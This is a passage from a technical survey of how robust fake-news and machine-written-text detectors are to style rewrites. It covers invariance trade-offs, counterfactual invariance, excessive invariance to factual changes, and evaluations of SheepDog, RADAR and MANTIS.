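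When the groups differ in size, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in the smaller group. If only a tenth of the articles are tabloid-style, a detector that flags 20% of each group may be wrong about just 6% of all articles but 60% of the tabloid-style ones. Partial independence lowers the minimum error. If the flagged shares differ by $d$, the same argument shows that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least $0.6 - d$.

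A few months earlier, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) had published a related bound in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data in a source domain and has to work in a target domain without labels. Let $d_Y$ be the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two domains' label distributions, and $d_Z$ the distance between their representations. This distance is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and runs from 0 to 1. If $d_Y \ge d_Z$, the error rates satisfy

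$$e_{\text{source}} + e_{\text{target}} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2.$$

For label shares of 80% and 20%, $d_Y$ is about 0.53, so perfectly aligned representations give a bound of 0.14. This bound is correct but much weaker than 0.6, and Zhao and colleagues note that it isn't the tightest possible.

They also show that alignment can do harm even when both domains have the same share of each label. In their example, the source data are numbers between −1 and 0, with positive labels in the upper half, and the target data are numbers between 1 and 2, with positive labels in the lower half. A classifier that labels every number between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors in either domain. An encoder that adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers aligns the two sets, but every point then has opposite labels in the two domains. For any classifier that uses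 the encoder's output, the error rates on the two domains therefore sum to 1. The equivalent for news would be an encoder that gives fake tabloid-style articles the same vectors as real broadsheet-style ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied gradient reversal to three digit datasets with different label proportions. Accuracy on the target domain rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source domain kept improving.

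The usual remedy is to require the vectors to be independent of style within each class. The vectors of fake tabloid-style articles must then have the same distribution as those of fake broadsheet-style articles, and likewise for real articles. A perfect detector can meet this condition because it flags every fake article and no real one in either style. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes this point for fairness, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes conditional matching for domain adaptation.

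### When pairwise invariance costs nothing

The bound doesn't apply to pairwise invariance, which doesn't require the detector to flag equal shares of the two groups. If content alone determines the label, a detector that reads only the content can be right about every article, even with the split of 80% and 20%. It also gives a text and its rewrite the same vector, because they have the same content.

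Marginal independence needn't reduce accuracy in training either if the defender rewrites every article in both styles, because each style then contains the same share of fakes. On ordinary articles, the detector can still flag 80% of those in one style and 20% of those in the other.

The label of the Millbrook item depends only on its content, but a detector that reads only the article can't check its claims with the hospital, and tone may be one of its better clues. Pairwise invariance removes that clue, which may reduce accuracy on ordinary articles. Accuracy doesn't always fall, though, since SheepDog's scores on unaltered articles rose at least slightly on all three collections.

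### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) gave the pairwise demand a causal definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let $Z$ be an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

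An LLM rewrite is an attempt to produce $X(z')$. Veitch and colleagues wrote before such rewrites were easy to make, so they looked for a condition that a defender could enforce with ordinary texts annotated with $Z$. They found that the right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Helpfulness votes on product reviews are an example of text causing the label, because people read a review before they vote on it. Suppose the sentiment of a review shouldn't affect the prediction, and half of the reviews of either sentiment are detailed. Readers prefer detailed reviews. Book buyers also tend to write positive reviews and to vote generously, so positive reviews get more votes for a reason unrelated to their text. The shares of reviews voted helpful might be:

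| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 90% | 60% |
| Negative review | 40% | 10% |

A predictor that uses only detail predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies marginal independence. It doesn't satisfy independence within each class, because among the reviews that readers found helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 60% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones. A penalty for that difference would push training away from the right predictor.

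In film reviews, the label (the star rating) causes the text, because reviewers have an opinion before they write. The attribute to ignore is the film's genre. Suppose that 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are favourable but only 20% of reviews of horror films are, and that in either genre, 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones contain clear praise. A predictor based only on clear praise predicts "favourable" for 74% of the romantic comedy reviews and 26% of the horror reviews, so it violates marginal independence, but within each class its predictions don't depend on genre. Enforcing marginal independence would make the predictor subject to the 0.6 bound.

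Veitch and colleagues proved that these patterns hold generally. If the label causes the text, a counterfactually invariant predictor's output is independent of $Z$ within each class. If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to $Z$, the output is marginally independent of $Z$. If the link instead comes from selection bias in the dataset and is purely spurious, the output is again independent of $Z$ within each class.

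They tested the theory by training BERT with a penalty for either kind of dependence. In one experiment, the model predicted the scores of clothing reviews, with altered spellings of "the" and "a" as a misleading cue. The score causes the text, so the class-wise penalty is the right one. With it, changing the cue altered only 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy.

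The wrong penalty can be worse than none. Another model predicted from a review whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, which again is settled before anyone writes the review. When Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, the model's predictions were more sensitive to the change with the marginal penalty than with no penalty. On the task of spotting contradictions between sentences, the class-wise penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst subgroup, while the marginal penalty didn't help.

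For fake news, it isn't obvious whether the text or the label comes first. A fact-checker reads an article and then labels it, so the text comes first. But someone who sets out to deceive chooses the tone to suit that purpose, and a dataset that labels articles by publisher fixes the label before the article is written. With good rewrites, the defender doesn't have to decide which order applies, because comparing the classifier's outputs on a text and its rewrite directly tests whether style alone changes the output.

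Rewrites also avoid a second weakness of independence, which is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. The useless detector described earlier is independent of style, yet it changes its verdict on every rewritten article. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts this limitation for reward models, which score the answers of language models. It enforces independence from attributes such as length because it is very hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else.

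The theory has limits for news, too. Veitch and colleagues assume that the content unaffected by style is statistically independent of style. If news stories about miracle cures are usually lurid, the assumption fails, and the penalty discards more information about the topic than it should. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) relaxes that assumption. Even a perfectly invariant predictor ignores any feature that style influences, including those that help establish whether a story is true. If a sober rewrite tends to name its sources, for example, the predictor can't use a named source as evidence.

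### When style is the signal

Detecting machine-written text is the clearest case of a task where content doesn't determine the label. If a language model paraphrases a human text, the content stays the same but the label changes from "human" to "machine". A detector with pairwise invariance would give both versions the same verdict and misclassify one of them, so its error rate on such pairs would be 50%.

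It still makes sense to train a detector to ignore some differences, such as which model generated the text, as Pu and colleagues did, but the detector has to keep whatever features separate human from machine writing. How well do those features still separate the two when someone alters the text to avoid detection?

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested this in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*. Their detector uses a style encoder, which contrastive learning has trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author, whatever the topic. It compares each new text with 100 unaltered examples from a language model. They compared it with a detector that had the same examples but an encoder of meaning, and with two that measure how predictable the words are to a language model, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The table shows the AUC on Reddit comments,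 where the unaltered column covers two test sets:

| Detector | Unaltered text | Altered text, average | Altered text, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65–0.71 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Binoculars | 0.66–0.79 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Meaning encoder | 0.67–0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Style encoder | 0.97–0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The examples give the style detector an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which were already weak on unaltered text, but can't explain its advantage over the meaning encoder. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that human writing has no single style, so a model trained only to seem less machine-like doesn't acquire any real person's style. They built a system that imitates a specific human author, and it evaded every detector they tried on single documents. Detection recovered when they pooled enough documents from the same source.

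The style encoder in that study learned from texts labelled by author. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) removed the need for these labels in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*. Their method, LUSR, has a language model reconstruct a human text from a machine paraphrase, using two vectors computed from the original. A frozen encoder of meaning produces one vector and the style encoder produces the other. The style encoder can reduce the loss only by supplying information that the paraphrase and the meaning vector lack.

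With five examples from the target model, LUSR scored 0.96 on a version of AUC that counts only false-positive rates up to 1%. The best earlier style encoder scored 0.89, and an encoder of meaning scored 0.62. LUSR stayed above 0.90 even when most of the machine texts were paraphrased, if the examples included paraphrases. A variant that needs no examples at test time beat a fully supervised classifier on unfamiliar language models (an ordinary AUC of 0.97 against 0.93) but did worse on unfamiliar subject areas (0.91 against 0.95).

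Even simple measures of style carry a lot of information about whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained a linear classifier on 14 features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. It separated human from machine text with 91.7% accuracy across eight models and five kinds of writing, but was less accurate on GPT-OSS 120B (79.5%) and GPT-5.4-mini (78.6%). It was also worse at telling unedited human texts from human texts that a model had edited (AUC 0.80) than from fully machine-written texts (AUC 0.97).

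The strongest results come from training on much more data. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained *MELD* on 10.3 million examples, including over a million machine rewrites of scientific passages alongside the human originals. Because the two versions match in topic and length, those features don't predict the label, and the encoder has to learn differences in writing. SheepDog does the opposite by balancing tone. MELD caught 99.2% of machine texts on the RAID benchmark, including altered ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUC was only 0.82 on machine texts that human experts had edited, but three other detectors scored lower, between 0.51 and 0.69.

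Li and colleagues do enforce invariance where it is harmless. MELD strips formatting and invisible characters from a text before classifying it, since these can change while the writing itself stays the same.

### Evidence that an adversary can change

Despite these results, style isn't reliable evidence in general. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that familiar signs of machine writing can reverse when a model imitates a particular author. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was about 0.99 on ordinary text from two older models but fell to 0.087 on one model's imitations of literary authors. The detector ranked most of the human texts as more machine-like than the imitations because the link between style and label had reversed, as in Wu and colleagues' attack on news.

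Style is also easy to alter. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited 11 commercial services that rewrite machine text to seem human. Seven commercial detectors gave the output of the most effective service an average "human" score of 0.96. But every service changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted passage in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which weren't reported speech. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11 to 58%. The services that evaded detection best did not reliably damage content more, so an evader may be able to succeed without much damage to the content.

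Rewriting machine text doesn't always help it evade detection. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a RoBERTa detector still caught 95% of machine texts after a model had rewritten them three times to sound more human. The verbs in these texts were already more varied than in human writing, and they became even more varied after the rewriting.

Keeping style as evidence can also harm honest writers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered human texts as well as machine texts. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUC of two trained classifiers by less than 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.29 for detectors based on word probabilities. This favours detectors that use style, although even before the swaps the two classifiers caught fewer than a quarter of the machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. One of the two, RADAR, wrongly flagged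 37% of human texts that had been machine-translated into another language and back. Whether such a text still counts as human is debatable, but a student who used a translation tool could be accused of cheating.

Despite these problems, a detector of machine-written text has to use style, because content can't replace it. A fake-news detector can use tone or ignore it. Suppose that half of all articles are fake, that content cues alone classify 70% of articles correctly and tone alone 80%, and that their errors are independent within each class. The best way to combine them is to follow tone whenever they disagree, which gives 80% accuracy. If an attacker reverses the tone of a share $a$ of the articles, this detector gets only 20% of those right, and its overall accuracy falls to $0.8 - 0.6a$. A detector that ignores tone stays at 70%, so it is more accurate when the attacker reverses the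 tone of more than a sixth of the articles.

The attacker controls that share, and restyling an article takes one prompt. A propagandist also loses little by writing soberly, as long as the false claim survives. Passing off machine text as human is harder, at least against a style encoder, because the text has to resemble a real person's writing, possibly across many documents. Tone is therefore less useful for catching a determined propagandist than style is for catching someone who disguises machine text. Tone is still worth using to detect fake news in a collection that nobody is attacking, such as an archive from before LLMs.

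## Can a classifier become too insensitive to changes of fact?

A style attack works when a change in wording alone changes a classifier's verdict. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its verdict when a fact has changed. "Millbrook Hospital has not stopped offering the influenza vaccine" is true, and deleting "not" makes it false without altering the tone. A detector that gives both versions the same verdict must be wrong about one of them.

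Suppose that a classifier $f$ labels a text $x$ correctly, that $x'$ is an altered version, and that $y$ stands for the correct label. The two errors are

$$f(x') \neq f(x),\; y(x') = y(x) \quad \text{(excessive sensitivity)}$$

$$f(x') = f(x),\; y(x') \neq y(x) \quad \text{(excessive invariance)}$$

The defences described so far all target the first error. Research on images suggests that some of them could make the second more common.

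### Images with different contents and identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea of excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a reversible image classifier, which turns a photograph into a list of as many numbers as the photograph contains, without losing any information. It uses only 1,000 of these numbers, as class scores. They combined the scores of one photograph with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

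The classifier's reversibility only made such images easy to find. It was about as accurate as ordinary networks of the time, and a gradient search produced similar images for ResNet-152, a standard network.

The geometry is the same as in the example of the vectors (0.2, 5) and (0.2, −5), which get the same verdict because the head doesn't use the second coordinate. This is harmless if that coordinate represents tone, but it can cause errors if it represents whether the hospital stopped giving the vaccine.

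Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough features to predict the training labels but not for using all the relevant ones. They propose a form of adversarial training in which a second classifier learns to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the network learns to make it fail. This moves information about the label into the scores. Gradient reversal against style does the opposite, removing unwanted information from the part that the head uses.

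### How robustness can force the error

Training for robustness can cause excessive invariance too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this for defences that make a classifier ignore every change up to a fixed size. The argument has four steps:

1. Take an image of a handwritten 3, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a different digit, say a 5.
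2. Measures of size such as the number of changed pixels don't match human judgement. Redrawing a few strokes can produce a 5, while moving the whole 3 sideways changes far more pixels and leaves it a 3. Some images of a 3 are therefore further away than $\varepsilon^*$.
3. If the classifier is robust only to changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, it may still misclassify the shifted 3.
4. If it is robust to changes larger than $\varepsilon^*$, it has to call the 5 a 3.

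A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. With a perfect measure, a classifier could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST. For each digit, an algorithm looked for a small change that would turn it into another digit, and 40 people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The table shows how often this happened, and how often the models agreed with the people on the successful images:

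| Permitted change | New human label | Undefended model agrees | Robust models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

The undefended model did best in every row, although some of the five robust models had been trained against other kinds of change. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 88% of the edits succeeded.

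The most striking case is a model whose designers had proved that it keeps the correct label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the right answer.

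Ordinary test scores don't reveal this weakness because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. A model can score well with a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST and still works after large changes to the image. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made such features less useful and reduced the excessive invariance, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

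### One word in a news story

In text, the size of an edit can be a very poor guide to its effect on meaning. Rewriting the Millbrook gossip item as newspaper prose replaces nearly every word and leaves it false, while deleting one "not" makes a true report false. A detector that ignored every edit up to the size of the style rewrite would also ignore the deletion.

SheepDog, however, requires agreement only between an article and particular rewrites, most of which keep the facts. The argument about images therefore doesn't prove that SheepDog must become insensitive to facts, but its alignment loss doesn't prevent this either. A detector that called every story about flu vaccines fake would have an alignment loss of zero. The detection loss would correct it only if the training set contained true stories on the same subject. The style attacks on SheepDog and AdStyle described earlier are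 all meant to keep the facts fixed, so a detector that had stopped reacting to facts could still do well against them.

The closest evidence comes from word swaps. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers to ignore synonyms and then tested them with antonyms. The task was MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A synonym attack succeeds if the verdict changes. An antonym attack replaces a single word with its opposite and succeeds if the verdict stays the same. These are the success rates of the attacks:

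| Training | BERT: synonyms | BERT: antonyms | RoBERTa: synonyms | RoBERTa: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER, which swaps in random synonyms throughout training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made antonym attacks 6 to 11 points more successful. A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training, offered less protection but left the antonym results almost unchanged, so a classifier can become more robust without becoming more invariant.

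SAFER's synonym lists may explain part of the effect. They contain each word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, where opposites such as "good" and "bad" often lie close together because people use them in similar contexts. Training with these lists may therefore have taught the models to ignore some real changes of meaning. Some antonym attacks counted as successful may also not have exposed a mistake, since swapping a word for its opposite doesn't always change the relation between two sentences. When Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed negations instead of swapping in antonyms, they found a trade-off on a task of identifying duplicate questions, but no significant one on MNLI.

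In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) found a weaker version of the same pattern with FreeLB, which perturbs word vectors during training. FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews altered by synonym attacks from 88.7% to 91.9%, but on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.7%. With RoBERTa, that drop was only 0.4 points.

Even normally trained BERT and RoBERTa missed more than half of the antonym changes, so excessive invariance can arise without robustness training. Current LLMs have a related problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and on negated versions of them. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37 to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for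 GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these repetitions may come from models treating the "not" as a slip, since "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question.

The models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues found that, inside four of the open models, negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type, such as another city. In one attention head of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the words that determine the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model switched answers, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't. The negation affected the model's processing in both cases, but sometimes too weakly to change the answer.

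This suggests that a news detector's vectors for "has stopped" and "has not stopped" may differ even when its verdicts match. Tramèr and colleagues also note that their argument applies only to a model's final classification, not to its earlier layers. A new head may therefore be enough to repair an output-level defence, but not a representation-level defence that has removed the fact from the vector.

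### Negatives that change a fact

Contrastive learning offers a direct remedy, which is to add altered versions of an article as negatives. Suppose that the true report about Millbrook has a similarity of 0.9 to a faithful rewrite, and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two unrelated articles. At a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{2} + e^{1}}{e^{9}}\right) \approx 0.001.$$

The encoder already identifies the rewrite almost perfectly, so training has hardly anything left to correct. Now add the version without "not" as a third negative, with a similarity of 0.85:

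$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{2} + e^{1} + e^{8.5}}{e^{9}}\right) \approx 0.47.$$

The softmax gives the faithful rewrite 62% and the altered one 38%, and nearly all the gradient on the negatives now falls on the altered version. If training lowers its similarity to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.02. The unrelated articles alone would not have made the encoder separate the two claims.

CLINE applies this idea during pretraining. Wang and colleagues continued training RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia. For each passage, they made a positive example by replacing about 40% of the tokens with synonyms and related forms, and a negative example by replacing about 20% with antonyms or random words. The contrastive loss uses only this one negative and compares vectors by their dot product, without a temperature. Two other losses train the model to restore masked words and to detect which words were replaced.

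They tested the model on pairs consisting of an original text and a version that people had minimally edited to change its label. The table shows the share of cases in which the model got every version right:

| Model | Film reviews (IMDB) | Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.1% | 65.0% | 43.9% | 67.8% |
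| CLINE, random negatives | – | 65.9% | 44.5% | – |
| CLINE | 88.5% | 72.2% | 47.8% | 69.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement disappears when the negatives are random passages. The altered texts therefore matter far more than the contrastive loss itself, just as the choice of rewrites mattered more than the loss in SheepDog. The absolute scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked each model's learning rate on the same edited test sets.

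The effect on the vectors themselves was less clear. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one word of a film-review sentence with a synonym or an antonym and checked which version stayed closer to the original. The synonym version was closer in only 42.5% of cases for RoBERTa and 42.8% for CLINE when they compared averages of the token vectors, even at the best layer. A word-by-word comparison gave 45.1% and 49.4%. The antonym version therefore still tended to be closer to the original, despite its opposite meaning. A version of CLINE built on BERT did better, raising the word-by-word figure from 47.0% to 66.8%.

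The "balanced" row in the table of word-swap attacks comes from a similar method that works during fine-tuning. If $d$ is the distance between representations, $x_s$ a version with synonyms and $x_a$ one with an antonym, Chen, Ji and Evans add the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big),$$

which stays positive until the antonym version is further away than the synonym version by a margin $m$. This cut the success rate of antonym attacks by more than 20 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary examples by more than about 0.3 points. But synonym attacks succeeded about two and a half times as often as against SAFER, so the method strikes a compromise between the two errors.

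Negatives for news need careful design, because if the altered articles share a distinctive tone, the encoder can separate them by tone alone. CLINE's random words create a similar shortcut by making the negatives look like nonsense. A good negative for Millbrook would match the faithful rewrite in fluency and style and differ only in the claim. Some unrelated articles must also stay in the batch so that the encoder retains information about the topic.

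### Can an output-level loss do the same?

The simplest counterpart at the output level is to add altered articles to the training set with their own labels. Cross-entropy then penalises the detector for giving "has stopped" and "has not stopped" the same label. With a consistency loss, one could instead require the two predictions to differ.

Both versions of the remedy require knowing how the alteration affects the label. Changing a fact in a true report usually makes it false, but the Millbrook story is still false if twelve collapsed nurses are changed to ten. A loss that required a different verdict for the altered story would cause an error. Contrastive learning is less likely to cause this error, because it can push the representations of the two false versions apart and the classification head can still label both fake.

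Yoon and colleagues developed an output-level loss for negated questions that doesn't need a new correct answer. Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) takes the shift that negation already causes in the model's logits and enlarges it until a different answer wins. Let $z$ be the original model's logits for the plain question and $z^{\text{neg}}$ those for the negated one. The target is

$$\tilde z = z + \beta\,(z^{\text{neg}} - z),$$

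where $\beta$ is the smallest number, at least 1, that puts another answer ahead of the original one by a set fraction of the original lead. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the softmax of this target, with a penalty for changing the answers to ordinary questions.

Suppose a news detector with two classes gives a true report a score of −3, a confident "real", and that deleting "not" raises the score only to −1, which is still "real". If the required fraction is one half, the target score has to be at least 1.5. The original shift of 2 must therefore grow to 4.5, so $\beta$ is 2.25, and the altered report gets a target probability of 82% for "fake". ALiT can only enlarge an existing shift, so it wouldn't help if the deletion hadn't moved the score at all.

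On Gemma 3 12B, ALiT raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. The new answers were almost always of the right type. Two alternatives that mainly penalised the old answer also made the model change its answer, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong type, such as something other than a city when the question asked for one. Ordinary fine-tuning on replacement answers kept the type right but made the model repeat the same few answers. An output-level loss can therefore reduce excessive invariance, but penalising the old answer isn't enough to produce a sensible new one.

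### Fact-altered news in a journalistic tone

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) inserted "not" or "no" into *New York Times* articles at points where a language model rated the insertion plausible, and labelled the altered articles fake. Detectors that relied on style failed on these articles. Even a detector that responds to the negation can't determine from the article alone which version is true, so it also needs evidence.

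*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines altered facts with evidence. The system, which is unrelated to the machine-text detector of the same name, has an LLM rewrite real articles in a journalistic tone with changed facts. Each rewrite uses one of five strategies: swapping a name, distorting a number or date, reversing an outcome, inventing a cause, or adding a made-up detail. In one case, the LLM changed the reported cause of an explosion from unknown to a badly sealed gas line.

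Training runs for five rounds. In each round, the LLM alters the same 500 real articles, and the detector, a DeBERTa encoder, trains with cross-entropy on the 500 results and 500 newly sampled real articles. The LLM then gets feedback: the words that most influenced the detector, the likely reasons for the detector's output, and suggestions for a more convincing fake. It also gets examples of fakes that the detector classified as real, and its weights undergo a small update.

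Either side can use retrieval from a collection of about 811,000 news articles. The LLM uses the three passages it retrieves as models of style, while the detector reads its three alongside the article as evidence. Ma and colleagues tested the detector on real news and deceptive variants from Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, whose iterative rewriting had lowered the AUC of a GPT-4o detector with retrieval by 17.5 points. The table shows the AUC of the trained detector, in percent, for three LLMs as the rewriter:

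| Retrieval | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 53.7 | 65.9 |
| Rewriter only | 61.7 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| Detector only | 71.9 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| Both | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 |

Without retrieval, a detector trained on altered facts does little better than guessing. Giving the detector evidence adds 6 to 13 points when the rewriter has no evidence. The benefit depends on finding relevant passages. Retrieval made no difference when the retrieved articles shared little wording with the article under test, and added 9 to 11 points when they shared more.

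The feedback helps less than the evidence does. With retrieval on both sides, the full method scored 3 to 7 points higher than a detector trained over the same five rounds against a rewriter that never adapted. These results come from one dataset, without repeated runs to measure chance variation.

How much RADAR's detector learns about facts is also uncertain. An LLM rewrote all of its fake training articles and none of its real ones, so the detector can partly tell them apart by the LLM's wording. In one example that Ma and colleagues analysed, the words that most influenced the verdict included "modifications", "prudently" and "handle", which the LLM had substituted without changing any important fact. Nobody checked by hand whether the rewrites had altered the facts as instructed. A cleaner training set would include two rewrites of every real article by the same LLM in the same tone,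 one that keeps the facts and is labelled real, and one that changes them and is labelled fake.

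## Does robustness carry over to styles and attackers not seen in training?

Robustness carries over in part, but less than the published scores suggest. A defender has to choose the training rewrites in advance, while an attacker can switch to another voice or LLM, or try again. In Wu and colleagues' tests of SheepDog, GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks. Other teams have since tested SheepDog on their own rewrites.

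### Retests of SheepDog

For *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, GPT-4o rewrote every test article, real or fake, with each of four emotions in turn. Both the rewriter and the prompts were new to SheepDog. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs:

| Test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.77 | 75.89 | 92.61 |
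| Joy | 76.11 | 75.11 | 85.90 |
| Anger | 84.22 | 75.95 | 88.43 |
| Sadness | 79.89 | 76.03 | 86.71 |
| Happiness | 71.67 | 74.66 | 87.41 |

SheepDog's accuracy barely changes on GossipCop, but it falls by 4 to 7 points on LUN and by 5 to 17 on PolitiFact. Its PolitiFact scores for joy and happiness differ by 4.4 points, or four articles out of 90, even though the two emotions are nearly the same. This difference roughly indicates how much a score on this collection depends on the particular rewrites. The test didn't include plain RoBERTa, so we can't tell how much accuracy loss SheepDog prevented. ENDEF, an older detector not trained on restyled articles, lost 15.6 points on the happy versions of PolitiFact, slightly less than SheepDog's 17.1.

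The same study extends SheepDog with background information that GPT-4o writes about each article, and adds an InfoNCE loss to match each article with its background. Together, these changes raised accuracy in ten of the twelve attacked cases, by at most 3.9 points, and the InfoNCE loss contributed less than a point on average. But GPT-4o wrote the background from the unaltered article, which a defender facing a real attack would not have.

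Tahmasebi and colleagues found clearer evidence of transfer. They rewrote real news with negative sentiment and fake news with positive sentiment, an attack that SheepDog had not been trained against. RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell by 21.5 points on PolitiFact and 16.1 on GossipCop, while SheepDog's fell by 11.5 and 6.4, so SheepDog's training prevented roughly half of the loss.

When they neutralised every GossipCop article, SheepDog's accuracy dropped to 51.9% because it labelled 93% of the real articles and 96% of the fake ones as fake. This result is harder to explain, since SheepDog trains on neutral versions of both classes and so shouldn't treat a neutral tone as a sign of fakery. It also conflicts with *MANTIS*, which neutralised only the fake articles and made the real ones more emotional. There, SheepDog's accuracy was 76.20% and its macro-F1 was 76.19, and the two figures would be further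 apart if it had flagged nearly every neutral article. The conflict probably comes from differences between the rewriters or a fault in one of the runs.

### Training on the hardest of six rewrites

MANTIS, from October 2026, is both a benchmark and a defence. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of every training article, two for each of three aspects of presentation:

- Writing style becomes that of a mainstream newsroom or a popular tabloid.
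- Emotional expression becomes neutral or stronger.
- Dissemination framing, meaning how the article invites people to share it, becomes useful public information or a bid for attention.

At each training step, the detector computes its loss on all six versions and learns from the one with the highest loss, together with the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell(x, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\max_{v \in V(x)} \ell(v, y)$$

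Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $V(x)$ is the set of six rewrites, and $\lambda$ is about 0.7. MANTIS has no alignment loss, so it is a form of labelled augmentation, like AdStyle. AdStyle looks for prompts that confuse the detector in general, while MANTIS chooses a rewrite for each article.

Suppose a detector gives the three respectable versions of the false Millbrook story probabilities of being fake of 27%, 40% and 20%, and the three lurid versions 95%, 93% and 90%. The version at 20% has the highest loss, 1.61. Choosing a version at random would give an average loss of 0.68, and half the time the choice would be a lurid version, which the detector already classifies correctly and would learn almost nothing from.

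Choosing the rewrite with the highest loss is also risky. If a rewrite changes a fact that decides the label, a good detector will predict a different label from the old one, and that rewrite will have the highest loss. Annotators found altered claims in only two of 60 pairs, but at that rate about 18% of articles would have at least one faulty version among their six, and choosing by highest loss would tend to select it.

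An attacker needs only one rewrite that works, so the main measure in *MANTIS* is the union attack success rate (UASR):

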